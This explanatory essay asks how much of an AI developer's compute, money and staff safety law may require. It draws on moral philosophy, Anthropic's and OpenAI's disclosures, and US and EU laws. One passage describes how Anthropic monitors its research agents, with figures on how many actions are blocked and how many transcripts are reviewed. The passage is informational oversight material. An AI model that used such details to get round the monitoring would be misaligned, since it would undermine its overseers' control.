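# How much of an AI developer's resources safety regulation may require

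## The question and the terms it needs

Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier systems. AI safety research studies how to keep such systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act against their developers' intentions. The work takes money, staff and compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much of these to devote to safety. Some legislators and researchers now propose setting this by law, either by fixing the share of a developer's resources that must go to safety or by fixing how safe its systems must be. Both kinds of proposal raise the question of how much a rule can require of a developer before it requires more than the developer owes.

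In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that the US government work up to requiring frontier developers to give at least 25 percent of their compute to safety research. A developer that objects that a quarter is too much could mean one of three things. It could mean that the extra safety isn't worth the compute, or that giving up that much compute would cripple the company, however much safety resulted. Or it could concede that the spending is worthwhile and that it can afford it, but argue that giving a quarter would be generous and that governments shouldn't require generosity by law. An estimate of the harm that safety research prevents would help settle the first objection, but not whether developers have a duty to give that much.

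### Duty, law and good judgement

Arguments about what share of its resources a developer should devote to safety often confuse three questions: what the developer owes without any law, what a state may require of it, and how much safety work is wise. The answers can differ for the same developer in the same year.

Without any law, a developer's obligations are moral ones. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a company offering an AI assistant has duties to its users like those of a trustee, because it controls features that affect them. On this view, the company may still run a profitable business and weigh commercial factors, but it may not act on those factors where doing so simply sacrifices its users' interests to its own. This gives a developer some idea of which motives it may act on, but it is hard to convert into a sum of money. The argument also concerns duties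 to users, and a catastrophe would harm many people who never used the product.

In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, a "duty of care", Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, and any limit on cost would presumably have to be part of that definition. What a state may require of developers need not match what they morally owe. States require many things that nobody had a natural duty to do, such as driving on the right or paying income tax at 23 percent rather than 22. They also leave some real duties unenforced, like the duty of gratitude.

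How much it is wise to require depends on the consequences. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who divides a developer's compute to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, subject to limits on the services customers lose and on the delay to any new capability. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should pay for extra safety compute. In the model, this means which source of compute removes more danger for each unit of service that customers give up. A developer could accept every equation and still deny that it has a moral obligation to divide its compute that way.

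To illustrate how far the answers can differ, suppose the wise share were 25 percent of a developer's resources, but a developer acting alone owed only 10 percent. The state could still secure the other 15 percent by paying for it out of taxes, or by requiring all developers to devote 25 percent at the same time, on the ground that the burden on each is lighter when its rivals bear it too.

### Where duty stops

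An act is supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty, so that not doing it is not wrong. The modern discussion began with J. O. Urmson's article "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Urmson argued that traditional moral theories sort actions into duties, permissible actions and wrongs, and that some actions fit none of these, such as a soldier throwing himself on a live grenade to save others, or a doctor volunteering to treat patients in a plague-ridden city. Pybus's *Saints and Heroes* (1982) recounts his argument that these acts are not duties, because nobody could tell the other soldiers that they should have jumped, or reproach the doctors who stayed at home. But "permissible" is far too weak a word for them, so Urmson wanted a further class. He saw duty as the minimum that people need from one another to live together and can demand like a debt, and the acts of saints and heroes as going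 beyond that minimum.

Urmson's extra class is often defined as acts that are good to do but not bad to omit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) points out that omitting such an act can lead to a very bad state of affairs. If nobody jumps on the grenade, for example, people die. Replacing "not bad" with "not wrong" avoids this difficulty. A developer that claims a safety measure is beyond its duty can therefore admit that skipping it would do harm, but must still claim that skipping it would wrong no one, which is harder to believe the larger the harm.

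Pybus rejects the whole category. She argues that praising the soldier morally means saying that people ought to be like him, and that someone who calls an ideal moral but feels no obligation to pursue it is confused. People must share the courage behind his act, but they will show it in different ways and need not seek chances to repeat the act itself. Applied to companies, her argument would stop a developer from calling heavy safety spending admirable while denying any obligation in that direction. It would not establish 25 percent or any other figure, because an obligation to have a virtue does not specify a particular act.

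One reply to Pybus is that "ought" is ambiguous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, "you ought to see the current Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, while "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may well state an obligation. Someone who praises the soldier is committed to the "ought" of recommendation, and perhaps to nothing stronger. This seems to leave room for acts beyond duty, but it doesn't help us find where duty ends.

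The American political philosopher John Rawls described supererogatory acts as ones that morality would normally require, except that the loss or risk to the agent exempts him. His version bears most directly on regulation, because it lets a large enough loss or risk turn a duty into an option. A cap on what developers must sacrifice would put a number on how much loss is enough. Whether morality grants such an exemption needs a separate argument, which belongs to the moral case for a cap.

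Two further points from the philosophical literature complicate extending the idea from soldiers to companies. First, many philosophers hold that a supererogatory act must be voluntary, so that it would be absurd to force anyone to perform one, however great the benefit. If that is right, a state that wants developers to go beyond their duty needs a justification beyond the goodness of the act, such as a fair division of a common burden, and a developer that pays its share of such a burden is no longer making a gift. Second, if a supererogatory act requires an altruistic intention, then governments and courts, being impersonal institutions, may be unable to perform one, and the same doubt plausibly applies to corporations. But a developer that resists a safety rule needs only the part of the definition under which declining to spend more is not wrong, and that part does not depend on anyone's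 motives.

### Three uses of compute, and an invented developer

A frontier developer can use its compute in three ways. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research means training more powerful models and testing better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. Unless the developer buys more chips, every extra hour of chip time for safety research is taken from serving customers or from capability research. The two kinds of research overlap, because safety work sometimes also makes models more capable, an effect known as spillover.

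The following accounts are for a hypothetical developer and are used in example calculations here and later. The split of compute (50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers) is the starting point of Gan's model.

| Invented developer, one year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 |
| Compute for capability research | 4.0 |
| Compute for safety research | 0.4 |
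| Compute for serving customers | 3.6 |
| Research and development staff working on safety | 0.1 |
| Other research and development staff | 1.5 |
| All other staff | 0.4 |

The company spends $8bn on compute and $2bn on staff, so it breaks even. Its safety work costs $0.5bn in total, which is 5 percent of revenue but a little over 8 percent of the $6bn it spends on research and development. Even the share it spends on safety today therefore depends on the base, meaning the total from which the percentage is calculated. The example also assigns a larger share of compute spending to serving customers than some real accounts do. Gan cites 2026 figures for one frontier lab in which at least 73 percent of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent here.

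A rule that a quarter of compute go to safety would raise the invented developer's safety compute from $0.4bn to $2.0bn. The company has no profit to cover the other $1.6bn, so it must take it from other uses of compute. If it takes it all from serving customers, their compute falls from $3.6bn to $2.0bn. If revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about $4.4bn a year, though higher prices might soften that. If it takes it all from capability research, research compute falls by 40 percent, from $4.0bn to $2.4bn. Progress slows by less than that, because in Gan's model the pace of research grows with compute raised to a power below one. With a power of one half, research would continue at √0.6, or about 77 percent, of its former pace. The same rule could therefore reduce this company's revenue by nearly half or slow its research by somewhat under a quarter, so any estimate of a mandate's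 cost depends on which use of compute it is assumed to displace.

### Fixing the spending or fixing the safety

A resource mandate is a rule that requires a developer to devote a stated amount or share of compute, money or staff time to safety. Examples include the 25 percent proposal and a bill by the California state senator Josh Becker. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), Becker's bill would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and undergo independent verification. The report doesn't give the percentage.

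An outcome standard sets the level of safety a developer must reach and lets the developer decide how much to spend. Alongside its compute shares, the AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling on the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may run, with 1 percent a month as an illustration. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), a bill that circulated in Congress in June 2026, contains a milder standard. It defines acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation by reference to the anticipated benefits of a frontier model, with no mention in that phrase of what mitigation costs.

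The two kinds of rule leave different things uncertain. Under the mandate, the invented developer knows that it will devote $2.0bn of compute to safety, but nobody knows how much safer its models will be. It could comply fully and still waste most of the money. Under an outcome standard, the public knows what level of risk it faces, as far as risk can be measured, but the developer doesn't know what compliance will cost. Meeting the standard might take $0.3bn or $6bn, or there might be no known method at any price. A limit on sacrifice would therefore be applied differently in each case. Lawmakers who write a mandate can check the figure against the limit once, before they pass it. Those who write an outcome standard would have to add the limit as an exception, and someone would have to verify each developer's claim to have reached it.

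### Two forms of limit

One way to limit what a developer must spend is to tie the limit to the good that the spending does. Write c for the cost of a safety measure to the developer and B for the expected harm it averts, that is, the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. A benefit-linked limit then requires the measure only if

c ≤ k × B

where k is a weight. With k at 1, a dollar of the developer's money counts the same as a dollar of harm to other people. A higher k favours those at risk, and a k below 1 lets the developer count its own dollar for more than someone else's.

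The other form is a sacrifice threshold, a cap that depends on the developer's resources and ignores the benefit:

c ≤ T

T might be a tenth of revenue, for example, or a fifth of compute.

The invented developer's extra safety compute costs $1.6bn, counting only the compute itself. If it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, B is $1bn, and the measure fails the benefit-linked limit at k = 1 but passes at k = 2, where the limit is $2bn. If it lowers the chance by a full percentage point, B is $10bn, and the measure passes even at k = 1, where the limit equals the company's entire revenue. A sacrifice threshold gives the same result in both cases. It excludes the measure if set at a tenth of revenue, or $1bn, and allows it if set at a fifth, or $2bn.

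Under a benefit-linked limit, a company could be required to spend everything it has if the danger is big enough, and the suggested dangers from AI run up to human extinction. A sacrifice threshold prevents this, but it ignores benefits and would allow a requirement to spend $1.6bn on useless work as readily as on vital work, so it would not be sensible to use it alone. A workable rule would require a measure only if it passes some comparison of cost and benefit and also keeps costs within the ceiling T. The ceiling would have to apply to a developer's total safety costs. Ten measures at $0.3bn each might all be worth the money, and each falls under a $2bn threshold, but together they cost $3bn.

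No one appears to have published an argument for a sacrifice threshold specifically for AI developers, so the reasons for and against one come mostly from ethics and from other safety law. Some related work leans towards the benefit-linked form. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that those who develop advanced technologies have a duty to use them for the benefit of humanity, and that the morally relevant cost of an action is its cost relative to the gains it can unlock. On that view, the duty holds even if building advanced AI is expensive in absolute terms. The argument is about sharing benefits rather than preventing harm, but a reader who accepts it will find a flat cap hard to defend.

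Gan's model, by contrast, contains a fixed cap roughly like T, although it protects customers rather than the company. The regulator may not take more than a set percentage of the services that customers would have received while AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. The main comparisons use 11.5 percent, a little over two months' worth. Gan assumes this figure rather than deriving it from the model, and also tests others. A sacrifice threshold for developers would face the same difficulty, because the idea of a cap does not determine how high it should be.

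### What happens at the limit

Suppose a new model must meet an outcome standard, the hypothetical developer could meet it only by spending $3bn, and the law sets a sacrifice threshold of $2bn. The law could excuse the developer from spending more than the threshold. The developer would then spend $2bn and release the model, and the public would bear the remaining risk. Or the law could require the developer to stop the activity at the threshold. The developer would not have to spend $3bn, but it could not release the model, and it might lose far more in earnings than the threshold was meant to save it.

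Current American proposals include powers to stop dangerous AI models. The planned SAFE AI Act would provide emergency authority to halt models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1bn in damage. In both descriptions, the power depends on the size or urgency of the harm, not on the developer's costs.

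Whether a threshold protects developers at all depends on whether reaching it excuses them or requires them to stop. Under an outcome standard, a developer can always avoid the cost of compliance by giving up the model, so a threshold that merely obliges it to do so adds almost nothing to its freedom. The exception is a danger that continues after the developer stops, as when other people already have copies of the model and the developer has to pay for monitoring or repair. A cap on spending would then save it money. In the ordinary case of an unreleased model, a developer that wants protection from a threshold has to ask to be excused, which means asking to go ahead with a risk it has not paid to remove. Urmson's soldier never has to ask for that, because the grenade was not his and, if he stays where he is, he has no activity of his own to stop.

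## What developers devote to safety now, and how it is counted

Whether a quarter of a developer's compute is a lot to ask for safety depends partly on how much the developer already gives. Anthropic estimated its own share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In a sample week, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Aditya Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This figure is not directly comparable with the 25 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests, because that proposal covers all of a company's compute, while Anthropic's figure excludes the compute it uses to serve customers.

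### One week at Anthropic

The sample week ran from July 13 to July 20, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. To calculate the share, Anthropic had to label its compute by purpose as best it could, which is hard because some work serves both safety and capability. For example, teaching a model to check its own reasoning may make it both more honest and better at mathematics. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and Anthropic therefore calls the 6 percent figure conservative.

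How conservative Anthropic's rule is depends on the amount of mixed work. Suppose that of every 100 units of research compute, 6 went mainly to safety and another 10 served safety and other purposes equally. Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the mixed work evenly would give 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would give 16 percent. An outsider who doesn't know how much work was mixed can't tell how much higher Anthropic's share would be under the other two methods.

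A week is also a short sample of work that comes in bursts. A large training run can take up much of a developer's research compute for weeks, so the safety share will be lower during the run than after it, even if safety researchers do the same work throughout. Unless other research uses the chips, delaying a run reduces total compute use and so raises the safety share, without anyone doing more safety research. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

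Safety made up about 12 percent of the research that AI systems carried out themselves. If that research is part of the same total, it used at most half of the compute, because 12 percent of half the total already equals the whole 6 percent that went to safety. A likely reason the overall share is lower is that it includes the big training runs, which are mostly capability work and which AI systems don't carry out on their own.

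Measuring compute may also understate Anthropic's safety effort. The company points out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. That phrase also covers informing the public and arguing for regulation, which use hardly any compute, so it could be accurate even though few people would call 6 percent substantial. He gives no number there, so his claim is hard to test.

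For now, all of these figures come from Anthropic. The company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and monitor its measurements. Amodei reports in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the first evaluators have started.

### What the accounts add

Anthropic's financial accounts give the sums behind these percentages. On October 26, 2026, it publicly filed an S-1, the document a company must submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). The following figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimated the last two rows from the filing.

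| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. Gan cites the other 73 percent as the figure for one frontier lab. The accounts don't list safety spending separately. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all its activities and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

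Together, the two sources give a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute for safety. If 6 percent of the $5.93bn it spent on compute for training, research and internal use over six months went to safety, that was about $0.36bn. The estimate is crude, because the sample week fell just after those six months and because Anthropic may not count all internal use as AI research. If it is roughly right, spending on safety compute was equal to 4 percent of all compute spending and a little over 2 percent of revenue.

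Revenue is a particularly unsteady base for measuring safety spending at a company growing this fast. If Anthropic had also given 6 percent of its research compute to safety in the first half of 2025, the cost would have been about $0.07bn, or 6 percent of its revenue at the time. A year later, the same share of research compute took about a third as large a share of revenue. A requirement set as a share of profit would have required no spending, because Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06bn in 2025 and another of $0.69bn in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

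To give 25 percent of its compute to safety, Anthropic would have needed about $2.2bn of compute for safety in those six months, $1.9bn more than the estimate. Taking the difference from other research and internal use would have cut the compute for those by a third, while taking it from paying customers would have cut theirs by almost four fifths. The invented developer's customers would lose a much smaller share, because Anthropic uses much less of its compute to serve customers than the invented developer does.

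Anthropic would have had difficulty buying more chips instead at short notice, since it says it is short of compute and cannot meet customer demand. Money was less of a constraint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's funds at $131bn, although it has committed to spending more than $500bn on compute over a decade. The main drawback of a requirement of this size would therefore have been that it displaced other work.

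Some sacrifices don't appear in a company's accounts. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, to keep to its mission. Companies don't record sales they never made, so a developer that holds back a dangerous product can lose a lot of revenue while its safety budget stays small. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic's S-1 understates its willingness to bear real costs for safety. The company has reasons both to overstate and to understate its sacrifices, since readers of Amodei's essays admire them but investors may not. A sacrifice threshold that counts forgone revenue would require an estimate of what the company would otherwise have earned.

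### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023, as Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to safety research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It set up a team for this work, called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike.

Newspapers often shortened this to "20 percent of its compute", which is a much bigger promise, because the words "to date" fixed the quantity in 2023 and OpenAI's compute has grown since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip for AI, at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 total is 20,000 chips, which is just over 1 percent of the 2025 total. "Secured" may have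 included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, but even a fifth of the 2024 total would have been less than 5 percent of the 2025 total.

The phrase "over four years" was also ambiguous. OpenAI could have meant that the team would have 20,000 chips throughout the four years, or that it would receive, in total, the computation 20,000 chips can do in one year, which is equivalent to 5,000 chips running for four years. The promise was four times as large on the first reading as on the second.

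OpenAI seems to have delivered much less than either version suggests. In May 2024 the magazine Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get compute. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, moving the remaining members to other research groups. This evidence comes from people who had left or wouldn't give their names. But OpenAI published no method of counting with the pledge, so it had given outsiders no way to check whether it was keeping the pledge.

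A law that copied the pledge's wording would also let the share of compute devoted to safety shrink, even if developers obeyed it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to 5 percent after one year and a little over 1 percent after two.

### What outsiders can estimate

Outside researchers can estimate a developer's total compute from the electricity its data centres draw, its payments to cloud companies and the number of chips it buys. Epoch AI puts Anthropic at the equivalent of a million or more H100 chips at the end of 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned the equivalent of about five million, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used somewhat less than half of them. Meta owned 2.3 million, but it also needs chips to choose what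 people see on Facebook and Instagram, and Epoch AI is unsure how many of them were left for AI development.

In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much computing power five developers use for research and how much they use for running models. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method. An earlier estimate put OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 at about $7bn, with roughly $5bn for research and training and $2bn for serving users. Estimating the share that goes to safety is much harder, because a chip draws about the same power whether it is running a safety experiment or training a new product. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what the developer discloses.

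The same percentage of compute can be a very different amount at different developers. By these totals, 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 85,000 H100s, and 5 percent of xAI's to a little over 30,000. If the quality of safety research depends on how many experiments a team can run, a smaller developer would have to devote a larger share of its compute to do equally good work.

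### Counting people and papers

Staff numbers raise problems similar to those of compute. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Making a dangerous model harder to steal is safety work by almost any definition, but making the service crash less often is useful to customers and has little to do with preventing catastrophe. The number of engineers alone doesn't show how they divided their time.

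Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI systems take over research. A safety researcher who directs fifty AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) counts as one member of staff, as does one who works alone. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. The company estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

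Anyone can count a developer's publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke gave only the titles to one of Google's language models and asked how likely each publication was to be about safety, capability or something else. Finke then converted the answers into a yes or no for safety and fitted a curve to each company's results over time. The safety share had been rising at OpenAI and had risen slightly at DeepMind. It had clearly fallen at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, given the company's reputation.

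Finke's method gives a short announcement the same weight as a two-year project, and Finke suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have started to publish more, so the results do not show that Anthropic lost interest in safety. Commenters noted that the study missed a separate Anthropic blog where much of the company's alignment research appears. They also pointed out that DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science research, which lowers its safety share for reasons unrelated to how it treats its main models.

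One commenter raised the more basic problem that frontier developers publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it. A company with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects might publish 8 of the first and 12 of the second. Safety would then make up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. If the company became more secretive about capability research, the safety share of its publications would rise further. Finke accepts that the link between the count and actual effort is dubious. Classifying the titles better wouldn't fix this, because the count would still leave out unpublished projects.

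### Which work counts as safety

Even with full access to a developer's records, an auditor would have to decide how much of the work on security, evaluations, monitoring and training for good behaviour to count as safety, since such work can also serve commercial purposes. Security keeps criminals and foreign governments from stealing a model, and it also protects trade secrets. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, may reveal that it could help someone build a weapon, and developers use many of the same tests to find out whether a model is ready to sell. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do damage and more attractive to customers.

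Monitoring is also hard to classify, because it protects against the kind of harm that safety rules are meant to prevent but isn't research. At Anthropic, an automated system screens every action of the company's research agents before they carry it out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 20,000 in all. A second system looks at the agents' work afterwards and picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which around 50 reach a person. The amount of monitoring a company needs grows with the number of agents it runs, so if monitoring counted as safety work, a developer that doubled its agents to speed up capability research would see its safety spending rise as well.

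Two proposals from November 2026 try to draw the boundary between safety and capability work. Both come from people who want to limit capability research, so they define capability work and treat safety as an exception. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They prefer to exempt some activities, including narrowly defined safety work, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count harmless work as capability work than exempt real capability work. Anthropic resolved its ties in the same direction, and doing so makes any measured safety share smaller.

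Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job run on their chips, including how long it took, the model and data involved, and the type of work. Their scheme classifies monitoring separately from research. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be tolerable for a limit on capability research, which uses a large share of compute, but it would be larger than the entire share Anthropic seems to give to safety.

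A developer's reported safety share could depend more on what is labelled safety than on anything the developer does. The hypothetical developer from earlier spends $0.4bn of its $8bn of compute on safety, or 5 percent. Suppose $0.2bn of its compute for serving customers goes to monitoring for misuse, and $0.4bn of its compute for capability research goes to evaluations and training for good behaviour. Counting these amounts as safety raises the total to $1.0bn, or 12.5 percent, without any change in what the company does.

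What to count as safety spending depends on the purpose of the count. A measure of how well a developer protects the public should include its misuse filters and security team, whatever the company's reasons for paying for them. A sacrifice threshold is based on how much the developer gives up, so it should exclude anything the developer would have bought anyway to protect its secrets and please its customers. A developer that wants to reach its threshold quickly has an incentive to include that spending.

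## What current laws and proposals would require

The main laws on frontier AI in the United States and the European Union require developers to write safety plans, test their models, report accidents and, in Illinois, pay for audits, but they do not set the share of its resources that a developer must give to safety. A developer can comply and still divide its compute between capability and safety research much as it did before. Rules that set a share exist only as proposals, and they would cost developers far more.

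### Plans, reports and audits

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The act, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A covered developer with revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the danger and how it protects the model from theft. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

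SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer but penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to give safety a fixed share of its compute, breaking the promise would be a violation on a plain reading of the act. But the penalty can't exceed $1m per violation, and Anthropic would have needed about $1.9bn of extra safety compute to reach a 25 percent share in the first half of 2026. A company could also replace its promise with a smaller one if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The act therefore makes it harder to abandon a promise secretly but does little about low spending.

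New York and Illinois have followed California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois act, SB 315, closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of both California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), these laws and parts of the EU's AI Act have reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting in common.

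Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Large developers will have 72 hours to report critical incidents, and from January 2028 they must hire independent auditors every year, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). No American law had required such audits before. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audits as checks on compliance, which suggests that a company with a modest safety programme could pass if it does what the act and its own framework require.

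To answer opponents' concerns, California's lawmakers dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100m to $500m.

### "Appropriate" resources in Europe

European rules come closer to regulating what developers spend. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply in other ways. But the European Commission has had powers to enforce the Act's duties since August 2, 2026.

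Measure 8.2 of the code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires a company's board to oversee the allocation of human, financial and computational resources to the people responsible for managing risk, in amounts "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". An appendix adds that teams testing the models must have "adequate compute budgets", adequate staff and enough time. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods.

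The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines "appropriate" in its glossary as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk. The definition does not mention cost, and a measure can be necessary for its purpose however much it costs. Under a benefit-linked limit, c ≤ k × B, a developer would not have to take a measure that costs far more than the harm it averts. The Code's preamble, however, calls for effort in proportion to the risk and recognises cheaper methods that achieve equal safety.

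A signatory has a good deal of control over what it must spend. The code requires it to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and, if they aren't, to add safeguards and assess the model again. This is an outcome standard, but the signatory writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It must justify those criteria and report to the EU's AI Office what resources it gave its testing teams. The Office can therefore learn more than outsiders can about safety spending, at least for testing.

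### Duties that depend on size

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that exceed both a compute threshold, which identifies models that might be dangerous, and a revenue threshold, which identifies companies that can afford the work. A frontier developer with revenue of $500m or less must still publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, but it doesn't have to write a framework or send the state summaries of its internal risks. In the act's findings, the legislature says it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but warns that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

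Lawmakers have therefore already accepted that what the law requires can depend on a developer's means as well as the danger it creates. But the revenue trigger only determines who has the extra duties, so a company with revenue of $600m has the same list of duties as one with $60bn. The trigger doesn't cap the cost of those duties, as a sacrifice threshold would.

Revenue is also a rough measure of a developer's resources. A developer with several billion dollars from investors but no product to sell yet would not face the heavier duties, while a small subsidiary of a large group would, because the act counts the revenue of affiliates. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the definition of a large developer still captures "well-resourced" ones, a term that could cover investors' money or compute as well as sales. Under the European code, small and medium-sized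 companies may likewise comply in simpler ways and may be exempt from some reporting.

### What compliance costs

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5m and $15m. A company that pays higher salaries might need $25m to do the same work. Alexander expected OpenAI to spend between $25bn and $75bn on training GPT-6, so testing would add at most about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than that, and suggested a figure of 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for what safety campaigners were likely to want next, which was outside audits, since enacted in Illinois, and chips that reveal their location.

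*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson 2024) had also argued that safety testing is too cheap, compared with training, to slow innovation. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of Alexander's estimate. At its early 2026 rate, the company spends about $12bn a year on compute for training, research and internal use. Alexander's $25m is 0.2 percent of that, and $250m would be about 2 percent. His estimate seems reasonable for a company of Anthropic's size, even if $25bn is too much for a single model. For a developer whose revenue has just passed $500m, $25m would be 5 percent of revenue.

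*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on Rohit Krishnan's blog Strange Loop Canon, objects to the way Alexander measured the cost. Krishnan argues that adding up the price of testing works only if a company can keep testing separate from its other work, which he thinks no organisation can do. He says new checks create more people to consult and more approvals to wait for, and make each round of research take longer. His example is Facebook's legal department, which he puts at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees. He thinks it slows the company by far more than its 2.5 percent share of the staff would suggest, although he grants that Facebook presumably finds the protection worth the delay. He also doubts that the young researchers AI companies compete to hire want to do more compliance work.

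Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that he had already multiplied by ten to allow for this friction, and that adding more would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost, but said that friction limits how fast an organisation can move rather than acting like a tax, and that the damage needn't be proportional to the spending.

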